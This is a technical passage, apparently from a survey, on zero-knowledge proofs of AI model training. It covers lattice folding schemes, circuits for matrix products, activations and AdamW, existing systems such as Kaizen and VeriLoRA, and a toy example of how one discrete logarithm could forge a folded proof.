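The real scheme needs more room for the norm to grow because its challenges are polynomials. With a limit of 2¹⁶ and base 2, each of the two statements has 16 digit vectors. Chen and Boneh estimate in *LatticeFold+* that the norm after folding is about 2kλb, where k is the number of digits, λ the security level in bits and b the base. With λ = 128, this is 2·16·128·2 = 8,192, well below the limit of 65,536. Since the norm can stay within the limit after every fold, its growth doesn't require fixing the number of folds in advance.

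The sumcheck in the third move ends with a claim about a weighted sum of the digits at a random point. Checking that claim directly would mean reading the whole vector, but folding preserves weighted sums, so the accumulator carries the claim to the next round. Boneh and Chen point out that a cheating prover can choose its folded vector after seeing all the challenges. The security proof therefore has to address the possibility that the extracted digits depend on the random point used to test them.

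The proof closes this gap with a property called relaxed binding. Suppose the extractor finds two candidates, v and v′, with the same digest. Both might be long, but s·v and s′·v′ are short for some small polynomials s and s′, each the difference between two challenges. Then s·s′·(v − v′) is still fairly short and its digest is 0, so it solves Module-SIS unless v = v′. The digits were therefore fixed before the sumcheck began, and the sumcheck shows that they are short.

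The folding circuit is larger than Nova's but still small next to a training step. In *Symphony*, Chen estimates that lattice-based schemes need a circuit of about 100,000 constraints to fold two statements, which would be 0.01% of a billion-constraint step. Chen's estimate for hash-based schemes is one to ten million constraints, although Arc's circuit is much smaller. Boneh and Chen suggest proving the last accumulator with a hash-based SNARK, and estimate that the proof would be under 100 kilobytes and take 2 milliseconds to check. An elliptic-curve scheme can produce a proof under 5 kilobytes.

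The digit vectors take up most of the prover's time. With a limit of 2¹⁶, base 2 requires 16 extra commitments for each statement. Base 16 requires only four, but the test in the third move must then allow 31 values, so its polynomial has degree 31 and the sumcheck is much slower.

### Shorter proofs of shortness

LatticeFold+ proves that a number is in range without writing out its digits. To show that a is a whole number from 0 to 3, in the ring with X⁴ = −1, the prover commits to the power Xᵃ. The verifier multiplies it by a fixed table polynomial,

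T = −X³ − 2X² − 3X,

and looks at the constant term. For a = 2, the product is T·X² = −X⁵ − 2X⁴ − 3X³ = X + 2 − 3X³, with the constant term 2. The four powers 1, X, X² and X³ give exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a prover who wanted to pass off a = 5 would have no power to commit to. The prover must still show that it committed to a power of X and not to some other polynomial, but a sumcheck of degree 3 is enough for that, whatever the size of the range.

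With 64 coefficients, one power of X covers a range of 64 values, which would otherwise take six binary digits. The prover needs a separate power for every coefficient in the witness, so it commits to many more polynomials. But multiplying by a power of X only shifts coefficients and flips some signs, so these commitments require additions instead of multiplications. The prover then commits to the resulting digests and sends a single digest. Chen and Boneh report that LatticeFold+ reduces the number of these helper commitments, compared with earlier schemes, by a factor of log d, where d is the number of coefficients. For 64 coefficients, that factor is about six.

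An alternative is to check the Euclidean length of the witness vector (the ℓ2 norm) instead of its largest entry (the ℓ∞ norm). Osadnik (2026), in *Improving LatticeFold+ with ℓ2-norm Checks*, does this with random projections. The prover multiplies the witness by a random matrix of small numbers to get a vector with far fewer entries. If the witness's norm is too large, the shorter vector's norm is almost certainly too large as well. The projection gives only an approximate bound, so a further step recovers the original bound exactly. Osadnik reports a substantially faster norm check than in LatticeFold+, with similar proof size and verification time, but the abstract gives no figures.

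The difference between the two norms could matter for training because the witnesses are long. A witness with a billion entries, each 1 or −1, has a largest entry of 1 but a Euclidean length of about 31,600.

### Lova and unstructured lattices

Lova, a scheme by Pham and colleagues, relies on plain SIS rather than a ring-based version, so an attack that exploits the structure of polynomial rings would not apply directly.

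Without polynomials, every challenge is a single number that a cheating prover can easily guess. Lova therefore folds many vectors side by side, with separate challenges for each. In the version that draws challenges from 0 and 1, a cheating prover succeeds with probability about 2kt/2ᵗ, for t vectors and k digits. With four digits, 128-bit security requires about 140 vectors. The final version uses −1, 0 and 1, because the norm check needs a third value.

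That norm check uses the sum of the squares of a vector's entries. If the sum is small modulo q, the vector is usually short, but a long vector can also have a small sum if the sum exceeds q and wraps around. Modulo 97, for example, the squares of (3, 1) add up to 10, while those of the longer vector (10, 0) add up to 100, which reduces to 3. Lova therefore first gets a rough bound from the extractor, which rules out wrapping, and then uses the sum of squares to make the bound exact.

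Lova is slow. Chen and Boneh call it less efficient in practice, and the Lova talk puts its timings for one fold under the heading "Single folding step (ouch)". With 1,024 equations, an unstructured matrix takes 1,024 multiplications for every number in the witness, while a ring version with fast polynomial multiplication might need around a hundred. Lova also has to do this for each of its many parallel vectors.

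### Neo, SuperNeo and small values

LatticeFold's constraints are over ring elements, and its sumcheck must also run over the ring, but a training circuit consists of ordinary numbers. *Neo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2025) adapts HyperNova to lattices so that the constraints can be over a small field, such as the 64-bit Goldilocks field that Plonky2 uses. It runs sumcheck only once per fold, over a slightly larger field built from the small one.

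To make the connection, Neo writes each number's digits as the coefficients of a polynomial. Garreta and colleagues give a simple algebraic description of the method. In base 2, 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, so it becomes 1 + X² + X³, and setting X = 2 turns the polynomial back into 13. The polynomial for 6 is X + X². Adding the two polynomials gives 1 + X + 2X² + X³, which equals 19 when X = 2. A verifier that adds digests of polynomials with small coefficients therefore also adds the numbers those polynomials stand for.

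The commitment takes less work for small numbers because their polynomials have fewer non-zero coefficients. In the abstract published by IACR (2025), Nguyen and Setty say that committing to a vector of bits takes 32 times less work than committing to a vector of 32-bit values. They call this property "pay-per-bit".

Commitments that take less work for values with fewer bits suit machine learning because developers often quantize models, storing the weights, and sometimes the activations and gradients, in 8 or even 4 bits. Committing to an 8-bit weight should take about an eighth of the work of committing to a full 64-bit number. Hash-based schemes lose this advantage, and elliptic-curve schemes keep only part of it.

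Some values in a training step are larger. The product of two 8-bit numbers takes 16 bits, and a sum of 4,096 such products takes 28. Rounding the sum back to 8 bits leaves a remainder of up to 20 bits, which the witness has to include. AdamW's moments usually need more precision than the weights. Quantization therefore probably saves less than the width of the weights suggests, and the saving depends on how the developer writes the circuit.

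Short values also help after the first fold. If lattice folding keeps every entry below 2¹⁶, an accumulator with a billion entries takes up just over 2 gigabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for elliptic curves. Machines folding along a tree can then exchange accumulators much more easily.

Neo works only for circuits that apply the same constraints to many numbers in parallel. Large matrix products are regular enough for this, but the circuit also has to hash, look up values and link the steps. SuperNeo removes this restriction. Nguyen and Setty present it as the first folding scheme to combine plausible security against quantum computers, commitments that take less work for values with fewer bits, arithmetic over small fields, support for general circuits and a small folding circuit.

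### Cyclo and slow growth

LatticeFold splits and checks both the new witness and the accumulator at every fold, while Cyclo checks only the new witness and lets the accumulator grow slowly.

The prover multiplies only the new witness w by the challenge r, so the folded vector is acc + r·w. If the entries of w are −1, 0 or 1 and each ring element has 128 coefficients, as in Cyclo's benchmark code, each fold adds at most 128 to the largest entry. After 100,000 folds, that entry is at most 12.8 million, under 2²⁴. If the prover instead multiplied the accumulator by r each time, the norm would grow exponentially.

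The extractor first recovers w, which the range check has shown to be short, and then subtracts r·w from the folded vector to get the old accumulator. This adds at most another 128 to the bound, whereas the usual argument would double it. Garreta and colleagues describe the growth as linear in both directions.

Cyclo still supports only a limited number of folds, though Garreta and colleagues call the limit generous. A larger norm bound also makes Module-SIS easier to solve, so the matrix needs more rows. For longer runs, they suggest occasionally using LatticeFold+ to make the accumulator short again. The slow growth depends on folding along a chain. In a tree, each merge combines two accumulators, and multiplying one of them by a challenge would make it grow much faster.

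Garreta and colleagues estimate that Cyclo's proofs are around 30 kilobytes, about a tenth the size of LatticeFold+'s, and report that Cyclo is faster in their benchmarks. For constraints over an ordinary field, Cyclo doesn't split any witness during the fold, because it uses Neo's method of turning numbers into short polynomials.

By August 2026, *PikkuFold* (Osadnik, 2026) had reduced what the prover sends in each fold to 5.5 kilobytes, not counting the commitments to the new inputs, compared with at least 30 kilobytes for Cyclo. Earlier lattice schemes commit to a split or otherwise transformed witness partway through a fold, which adds dozens of kilobytes. PikkuFold instead applies random projections in layers until the result is short enough to send openly. Smaller messages help because the circuit in a step-by-step proof has to hash them at every step.

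### Symphony and the hashes in the circuit

In all the step-by-step schemes so far, the circuit must recompute the Fiat–Shamir hashes that produce the challenges. Chen says this hashing is the largest part of the folding circuit. Hashing inside the circuit also weakens the security argument, which treats the hash as a random function, and recent attacks on Fiat–Shamir have made that weakness a greater concern. These circuits usually use hashes such as Poseidon, and a16z crypto says it has no confidence in the security of such hashes.

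Chen (2025), in *Symphony*, folds so many statements at once that the prover no longer needs a chain of circuits that check one another. One fold takes in 1,024 statements or more. The verifier could then in principle read the folding messages and recompute the hashes itself, but for 1,000 statements the messages come to over 30 megabytes. Symphony shortens them as follows:

1. The prover commits to each folding message and computes the challenges by hashing the commitments, which together take up less than a kilobyte.
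2. The verifier receives the commitments and recomputes the challenges outside any circuit.
3. The prover makes one SNARK showing that the committed messages pass the folding verifier's checks for those challenges, and another for the folded statement.

The SNARK in the third move must work directly with committed values, so that its circuit doesn't have to open the commitments by hashing. The circuit then consists mostly of a few ring multiplications for each statement.

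Folding only once also makes the norm easier to control. The extractor loses some precision in the bound, but the loss can't build up over thousands of steps, so an approximate range proof is enough. Symphony projects the witness onto a shorter list and applies LatticeFold+'s test with powers of X to that list. According to Chen, this takes d times less work than the LatticeFold+ version, where d is the number of coefficients in a ring element, typically 64.

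A single fold can't take many more than a thousand or so statements, because the circuit grows in proportion to their number. Chen describes an extension that squares this number to about a million, which would be enough to cover a very long run with one statement per optimizer step. The extension uses a matrix with extra structure, and Chen lists basing it on the standard Module-SIS assumption as an open problem.

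Symphony lacks some of IVC's advantages for training. The developer gets a proof only after each complete batch of statements, not after every step. A prover with little memory also has to go through the data several times, about 2 + log log n passes for n values, or about seven for a billion, so it would have to store the witnesses for all the steps in the batch or repeat the training to recreate them. Repeating the training is probably acceptable, since running an ordinary training step takes far less computation than proving one.

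An unofficial summary of *Symphony* gives projected proof sizes of under 200 kilobytes and verification times in the tens of milliseconds. It also gives a further prover speed-up of about eight times for witnesses made of 8-bit numbers.

A less drastic way to reduce hashing is to avoid sumcheck, which requires a new challenge in every round. *ProtogaLattice* (Balbás, Nitulescu and Plançon, 2026) adapts the polynomial methods of Protostar and ProtoGalaxy to lattices. Each fold then takes only four hash calls, not counting those in the range proof.

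### Hiding the folded witnesses

The messages that a prover sends during a fold can reveal something about the weights and data. Dall'Ava (2026), in *LatticeBlindFold*, notes that this applies to SuperNeo, LatticeFold, LatticeFold+ and Cyclo. A developer can ignore the leak only if it folds everything in-house and publishes only a final zero-knowledge proof.

Hiding a witness is harder with lattices than with elliptic curves. On a curve, the prover can add a random vector with entries from the whole field, which makes the sum completely random. With an Ajtai commitment, the mask has to be short, and a short mask hides less. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 and the mask is a random whole number from −10 to 10. A sum of 11 is possible only if the secret is 1, but the sums from −9 to 9 are all equally likely whatever the secret is. The prover can discard any sum outside that range and try again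 with a new mask, a method called rejection sampling.

LatticeBlindFold applies rejection sampling to SuperNeo and masks the sumcheck messages. The masks have to be much longer than the witness, so the prover has to split vectors into more digits. With Dall'Ava's parameters, the prover needs 31 digits, or 26 in a simpler variant, while SuperNeo needs only a small fixed number. Proving time, verification time and communication increase by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the witness length.

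Dall'Ava calls the scheme a first step. It covers a single fold with a live verifier, and the security figures don't include the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Dall'Ava doesn't claim that the scheme can be used recursively, so for now it can't hide the steps of a whole training run.

### Public implementations

The published software is mostly experimental. Nethermind maintains a Rust library for LatticeFold, which it describes as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. The library includes the non-interactive folding scheme, the Ajtai commitment, and R1CS and CCS constraint systems. Nethermind's *Latticefold and lattice based operations performance report* uses a ring over the Goldilocks field with 24 coefficients instead of 64. Multiplication in this ring splits into eight small multiplications between groups of three numbers. The same approach over the 31-bit BabyBear field would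 need groups of nine numbers to be secure, which is one reason a smaller field isn't automatically faster.

The code that Garreta and colleagues released with Cyclo measures the speed of ring arithmetic and calculates message sizes. It isn't a complete prover, so Cyclo's running times are partly estimates. The NightStream project plans to build a more complete system. Its proposal to LF Decentralized Trust Labs, an open-source incubator, doesn't specify whether it will use LatticeFold, Neo or a similar scheme.

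Lattice commitments are more developed in proof systems that don't use folding. a16z crypto has released one such system, Lattice Jolt, as open-source software. It proves more than two million processor cycles per second on a laptop and over ten million with the laptop's graphics chip, according to The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance*. Its proofs are smaller than 100 kilobytes. Lattice commitments can therefore be fast in working software, but Lattice Jolt doesn't have to control the growth of an accumulator over thousands of folds.

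## What proofs of real training have been built?

Folding and recursion both start from a circuit for one training step. Researchers have built such circuits for image classifiers, for a small recurrent network and for fine-tuning language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most systems that combine steps into one short proof handle networks of about ten million parameters, and the system for the largest models proves each step separately.

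### From an optimizer step to a circuit

Matrix products make up most of a training step. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input X by its weights W. In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix G, the gradient of the loss with respect to XW, and computes two more products. XᵀG is the gradient for the layer's own weights, and GWᵀ goes to the layer before. (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.)

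A circuit that repeated all these multiplications would be enormous, but a random test can check a product with much less work. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The verifier picks random weights for the rows of A, say −2 and 3. The weighted sum of the rows is (7, 8).
2. The verifier picks random weights for the columns of B, say −1 and 2. The weighted sum of the columns is (7, 9).
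3. Applying both sets of weights to C gives 121, which should equal 7·7 + 8·9, and does.

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, C would have given 127. The right-hand side of the check is a sum of products, so the prover and verifier can run sumcheck on it, which leaves one claim about A and one about B. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the prover's extra work is proportional to the 17 million entries in each matrix. The product itself takes 69 billion multiplications, which the prover does only once, in the ordinary way.

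Many training systems connect these checks with the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It begins with a claim about the circuit's output, uses sumcheck to turn that into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the inputs. The prover commits to the inputs but not to all the values in between.

Activation functions interrupt this chain because most of them aren't polynomials. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, and in the backward pass it lets a gradient through only where the input was positive. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the prover supply the absolute value z′ of each input z, and a bit s that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The circuit then checks three equations:

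- z = (2s − 1)·z′
- output = s·z′
- gradient passed back = s · gradient received

For z = −3, z′ is 3 and s is 0, so the output is 0 and no gradient passes. The circuit must also check that z′ isn't negative. Otherwise the prover could use z′ = −3 and s = 1, which satisfies the first equation and gives an output of −3.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, use more complicated functions. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division by subtracting the same number from every score, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1. The exponentials come from lookup tables. A single table for all 16-bit inputs would have 65,536 rows, but e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺²⁵⁶ᵇ⁾ equals e⁻ᵃ·e⁻²⁵⁶ᵇ, so two tables of 256 rows and one multiplication are enough. Because the prover chooses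 the number to subtract, the circuit should also check that the probabilities add up to about 1, but this check isn't among the three conditions that the paper lists for softmax.

Every product of two fixed-point numbers also needs rounding, and the prover uses another table to show that the remainder is in the allowed range. Lookups take much of the proving time, although they account for little of a transformer's arithmetic. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran the VeriLoRA software and found that lookups took 27–39% of the time.

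The optimizer comes last. For each weight, AdamW keeps an average of recent gradients, m, and an average of their squares, v. With common settings, and leaving out some small corrections, it computes

m′ = 0.9m + 0.1g and v′ = 0.999v + 0.001g²,

where g is the new gradient, and then moves the weight in proportion to m′/√v′. The averages are simple constraints. For the square root, the prover supplies a whole number s and the circuit checks that s² ≤ v′ < (s + 1)². The new averages then go into the next training state. All this involves several roundings for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need several billion range checks for the update alone. Liao and colleagues prove a simpler update, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate and needs no moments. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, include AdamW, but only for a small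 set of added weights.

### Tying each batch to the dataset

The circuit also has to use the right examples from the committed dataset. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) marks the batch with a vector that has a 1 for each chosen example and a 0 for every other one. This works well with sumcheck, but the sums run over the whole dataset at every step. That is acceptable for the linear and logistic regressions in Sharma's thesis, which take about 3 seconds per step, but would be impractical for a language model's training text. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues) uses a Merkle tree instead, so the circuit handles only the batch and checks one path for each example.

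Akgül and colleagues offer a public way of choosing the batch, which anyone can replay, and a private one that hides which examples the developer used. They also commit to a list of data sources, with their licences and quotas for how much each source may contribute.

These links can easily have gaps. Sharma found that the verifier for linear regression didn't check that each error was the difference between the prediction and the label, so a dishonest trainer could have invented the errors and therefore the gradients. Sharma fixed this, but a second gap remains. The trainer commits to the data by column for the training proof and by row for a check on where the data came from, but nothing forces the two commitments to contain the same data. A trainer could therefore train on one dataset and pass the provenance check with another.

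### Fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic

The systems in this section use fixed-point arithmetic, with a fixed step size such as 2⁻¹⁶. Each floating-point number has its own exponent, so its step size shrinks with the number. In fixed-point, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ rounds to zero because it is less than a tenth of 2⁻¹⁶. AdamW also needs the gradient's square, which is 10⁻¹². The developer can use different step sizes for weights, gradients and moments, but each step size has to suit every value of its kind throughout the run.

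Floating-point and fixed-point sums also round differently. BF16, a common floating-point format for training, keeps eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which varies between GPUs and software versions. GPUs usually add in a longer format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. In fixed-point, the prover can add all the products exactly and round once at the end, so the order doesn't matter.

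A developer who trains in fixed-point from the start may lose some accuracy. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3% in fine-tuning, where the weights change little. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether number formats that suit proofs also preserve accuracy in training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose to prove the floating-point operations themselves, with a virtual machine for frontier training.

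In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try a third approach, in which both the prover and the verifier work with rounded numbers. The prover claims that an output is close to the exact result of the circuit. An honest prover always succeeds if the output is within a small distance of that result, and any prover almost certainly fails if the output is off by more than a larger distance. Between the two distances, the verifier may accept or reject. In principle, a developer could prove a floating-point result this way without making a fixed-point copy of the computation.

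Rounding makes it easier for a prover to cheat. In a finite field, a false polynomial almost never agrees with the true one at a random point. With rounded numbers, the verifier also has to accept values that are only close, and a false polynomial may be close to the true one at many points. For example, a difference of 0.1·(x − 1) is only 0.001 at x = 1.01. A cheating prover could reduce the error a little in each round until it was small enough to pass. Earlier work had solved this problem only for sumcheck. Das and colleagues extend the solution to whole circuits by taking every random point from the unit circle in the complex numbers, where they can limit how much an error is likely to shrink. They also set the tolerances backward from the input layer, so that a large error in the output stays above the tolerance at every later check.

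The method needs very precise numbers. According to Das and colleagues, their proof works if the number of bits is roughly proportional to the circuit's depth, the longest chain of operations in it. A large transformer's forward and backward passes are thousands of operations deep, so by this bound an honest result would have to be accurate to thousands of bits, compared with eight in BF16. Fewer bits may be enough in practice, but the result is a theorem without an implementation. Tolerating small numerical errors would also be risky in a long run, because a dishonest developer could push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at every step.

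### Proving many steps side by side

zkDL proves many training steps together without forming a chain. Its prover has to commit to the values on both sides of every ReLU anyway, which splits the run into separate calculations, one for each layer of each step. The prover can handle these in any order. Sun and colleagues stack the matrices from similar calculations into one three-dimensional block and run sumcheck on the block. Reducing 1,024 matrix products to one takes only ten extra rounds.

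Stacking also saves space. zkDL uses Hyrax, a commitment scheme based on Pedersen commitments. The size of a Hyrax commitment grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a commitment to 100 stacked matrices is only ten times as large as a commitment to one. On a GPU, zkDL takes less than a second to prove one update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters on a batch of 64 small images.

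Like any single proof of a whole run, this one needs a lot of memory. For this network, the weights from 1,000 steps come to ten billion numbers, not counting gradients or activations. The prover and verifier also have to agree on the number of steps in advance.

### Chains for small networks

In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues used their system, Kaizen, to show that a chained proof could cover the training of a realistic image classifier. Kaizen was the first to do this, and at least three other systems now join many training steps into a single proof.

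| System | What it trains | Proving time | Final proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network for text, 12 million parameters | 70.1 seconds per step | 165 KB | 20 ms |
| VeriDP | Networks with up to 11.2 million parameters, with privacy noise | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example | 3–4 KB | 2–5 ms |
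| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Small additions to a language model | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | 4–6 MB | under 200 ms |

Kaizen makes a GKR proof for each step and composes these proofs recursively, along with polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate across steps. This design is 24 times faster than generic recursion and uses 27 times less memory. Some later papers quote different figures from an earlier version of the paper by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, such as 22 minutes per step and a speed-up of 43 times.

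Kaizen takes more than 900 times as long per step as zkDL, with a quarter as many images, but chaining explains only part of the difference. VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so each parameter is used in many more multiplications than in a simple network of the same size. zkDL also runs on a GPU and uses different commitments.

Hirner, Krieger and colleagues report in *Orion's Ascent* that the slowest part of Kaizen is committing to values that depend on the data and weights. They designed a circuit for a reprogrammable chip that makes these commitments up to 241 times faster than ordinary software. Kaizen as a whole would speed up much less, because its other parts would take as long as before. Xia and colleagues give the example of a GPU system that made sumcheck eight times faster but total proving only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster.

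*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, its backward pass goes back through all the positions and adds up their contributions to each weight's gradient. The circuit therefore has to link the hidden states within a training step as well as the training states between steps. SUMMER is 8.5 times faster than the baseline IVC system and uses 11.6 times less memory. Its time per step is about a thirteenth of Kaizen's, but the networks are too different for this to show that SUMMER's method is faster.

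VeriDP covers differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one example. The trainer caps the length of each example's gradient, averages the results and adds random noise. With a cap of 1, for instance, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The circuit checks all three steps and generates the noise itself, using a formula that turns evenly distributed random numbers into ones that follow a bell curve. The random seed has to come from a process the trainer can't control, because otherwise the trainer could try many seeds and keep the one with the most convenient noise.

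Privacy makes the proof much larger because the prover needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas in ordinary training it can work with the gradient of the whole batch. For a network with 11.2 million parameters and a batch of 256, the separate gradients contain almost three billion numbers. At 8.5 seconds per example on a single processor core, proving one step would take 36 minutes. Memory is the main limit. Xia and colleagues tested VeriDP on two tiny models, with 17 and 513 parameters, and the proof took 92 and 143 times as long as the training step, respectively.

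Chaining helps most with checking the proof. Confidential-DPproof, an earlier system for private training, puts the whole run into one circuit, so its proofs and checking time grow with the number of steps. Only the auditor who took part in the proof can rely on its result, while anyone can check a VeriDP proof. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed VeriDP partly for federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server. The server can check each proof before using the update.

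### Transformers, through small additions

So far, proofs of transformer training steps cover only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a frozen matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has eight columns, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 17 million. This makes the training state much smaller, but each step still runs the data forward and backward through the whole model.

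VeriLoRA proves such steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds per step on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Xia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with VeriLoRA, reran the software and found it somewhat slower on long texts. The table shows the time and GPU memory for one step.

| Model | Length of text | Proving time | Time to check | GPU memory |
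|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 14 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 40 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s | 56 GB |

Longer texts produce more intermediate values, which the prover has to commit to and open. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights takes about 12 seconds regardless of text length. The proof for one step of the 7-billion-parameter model allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

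Proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, by the original estimate. Xia and colleagues list a factor of 11,100 for the 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, but this would mean that running the step took 23 milliseconds. An A100 would take about 180 milliseconds to do that much arithmetic even at its top speed, so the estimate of 1,000 is probably closer.

VeriLoRA makes a separate proof for each training step and doesn't combine them. At the measured speeds, proving 1,000 steps of the 7-billion-parameter model would take 70 hours, and checking the proofs would take another 11. A folding scheme or recursion could remove most of the checking time, but would add to the prover's work.

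Full training would take even longer to prove. In LoRA, the prover commits to the frozen weights once, which takes VeriLoRA 156 to 554 seconds. In full training, all the weights change, so the prover would have to commit to them again at each step. For these models, that would take longer than the rest of the proof. The prover would also have to prove a gradient for every weight matrix, most of which LoRA doesn't compute.

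Akgül and colleagues do join the steps of LoRA fine-tuning. They combine the proofs for each epoch (one pass through the data), then combine the epochs into a certificate for the whole process, starting from a public model. Their reported times are far shorter than VeriLoRA's for the same length of text, even though the update includes AdamW. However, Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, and they didn't run this system themselves, as they did six others. Akgül and colleagues conclude that end-to-end verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but without the model's size, their timings are weak evidence for that.

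### Whole runs

The main results for all these systems are times per step or per example, and none is a total for training a large network from start to finish. At Kaizen's speed, one pass over 50,000 images would take about a month to prove, and image classifiers usually need many passes. Some researchers therefore avoid proving the steps at all.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that the final model is close to the best possible one, so the prover's work doesn't grow with the number of training steps. This suits models such as logistic regression, where the loss has a single lowest point and a gradient near zero shows that training has come close to it. A deep network's loss has many low points, so a gradient near zero would be much weaker evidence of how the developer trained it.

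Liang and colleagues prove only the finished model's score. On texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, and not a complete proof. Xia and colleagues measured 95 seconds for a VeriLoRA step, which includes a backward pass, with a 13-billion-parameter model and the same text length. This suggests that the method of Liang and colleagues saves time mainly because the developer makes one proof instead of thousands. The programs and hardware differ, however, so the comparison doesn't show that a backward pass adds no proving time.

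### Recursion, folding and quantum computers

The SUMMER, VeriDP and Verifiable Fine-Tuning papers use "fold" to mean merging finished proofs. The prover proves each step, then merges that proof with the earlier ones. Nova and the lattice schemes merge statements before proving them, so the first three systems and Kaizen are closer to recursive verification than to folding. SUMMER uses Merkle trees to merge its proofs and commitments, and Merkle roots can't be folded.

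So the main saving from folding is still untested on real training. Kaizen and SUMMER beat generic recursion, but that result doesn't show how they would perform against a folding scheme built around the same step circuit.

Most of the systems would also be vulnerable to quantum computers. VeriLoRA and zkDL use commitments based on discrete logarithms, and Sharma's protocol uses KZG commitments on an elliptic curve. VeriDP's proofs are 3 to 4 kilobytes, much smaller than typical hash-based or lattice-based proofs, so it probably relies on elliptic curves too.

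Kaizen comes closest to post-quantum security. According to Hirner and colleagues, its inner proof system is Orion, which is based on hashes and error-correcting codes. But the whole chain is post-quantum only if the outer proofs that check the inner ones also avoid elliptic curves. SUMMER's Merkle trees depend only on a hash, but its sumcheck proofs also need a polynomial commitment, which could introduce a less secure assumption.

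Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could run a complete large language model workload. They compared commitment schemes on a single transformer block, using the same GKR prover for each. With Orion, which is hash-based, proving took 9.3 seconds, compared with about 14 seconds for two elliptic-curve schemes, and checking took less than half as long. The proof was about seven times as large, at 6.56 megabytes. Orion also used a smaller field, which probably accounts for part of its speed, but on this evidence post-quantum commitments don't have to make proving slower.

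## Which of the underlying assumptions still stand?

Nova and its relatives are secure only if nobody can compute discrete logarithms on the elliptic curves they use. Most lattice folding relies on Module-SIS, and hash-based recursion relies on a strong hash function and some mathematics about error-correcting codes. Between 30 November and 6 December 2026, confidence fell in elliptic curves and in the structured lattices behind Module-SIS. Anthropic published its lattice result, so anyone can check it. Nobody has published an attack on elliptic curves, but there are official statements and a serious warning from the Ethereum Foundation, and much of the rest is rumour.

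### How one discrete logarithm forges a run

In the one-weight example used earlier to explain Nova, a prover wrote b = 77 instead of 76 in step 2, to get a new weight of 23 instead of 25. After folding, the second constraint needed an error entry of 34, but the folding formula gave 59, so the check failed. But the verifier holds only a digest of the error vector, so the false step would pass if the prover could open that digest to a vector with 34 in place of 59.

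To keep the numbers small, suppose the digest covers this one entry, with 7 as the base for the value and 5 as the base for the random mask that hides it, modulo 389. With a mask of 10, the digest is 7⁵⁹·5¹⁰ = 184. A prover who has worked out the discrete logarithm, 5 = 7¹⁸, can then proceed as follows:

1. Write the digest as a power of 7. The exponent is 59 + 18·10 = 239, which is 45 modulo 97.
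2. Look for a mask m that gives the same exponent with 34 as the value, so that 34 + 18m = 45 modulo 97. The answer is m = 6.
3. Open the digest as 34 with the mask 6. The verifier computes 7³⁴·5⁶, gets 184, and accepts.

The constraint now holds, since 6·7 + 34 = 76, and the accumulator contains a false step.

The attack gets no harder when a step has a billion constraints, because the prover can design a false step that breaks only one of them. Only one error entry then has to change, which takes one discrete logarithm between the curve point for that entry and the point for the mask. A useful constraint to break is the one that compares the incoming hash with the claimed history. The prover could then start from any weights and any step count and continue honestly, passing off one genuine optimizer step as a million steps, as with the 2023 flaw. HyperNova has no error vector, so the prover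 would have to alter the folded witness instead, which takes a few discrete logarithms.

The curve points are public and stay the same across proofs, so an attacker has to compute the logarithm only once, and every forgery after that takes little computation. With HyperKZG, one logarithm reveals the secret from the trusted setup. A thief emptying cryptocurrency wallets, by contrast, needs a new logarithm for each key.

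### Estimates for quantum computers

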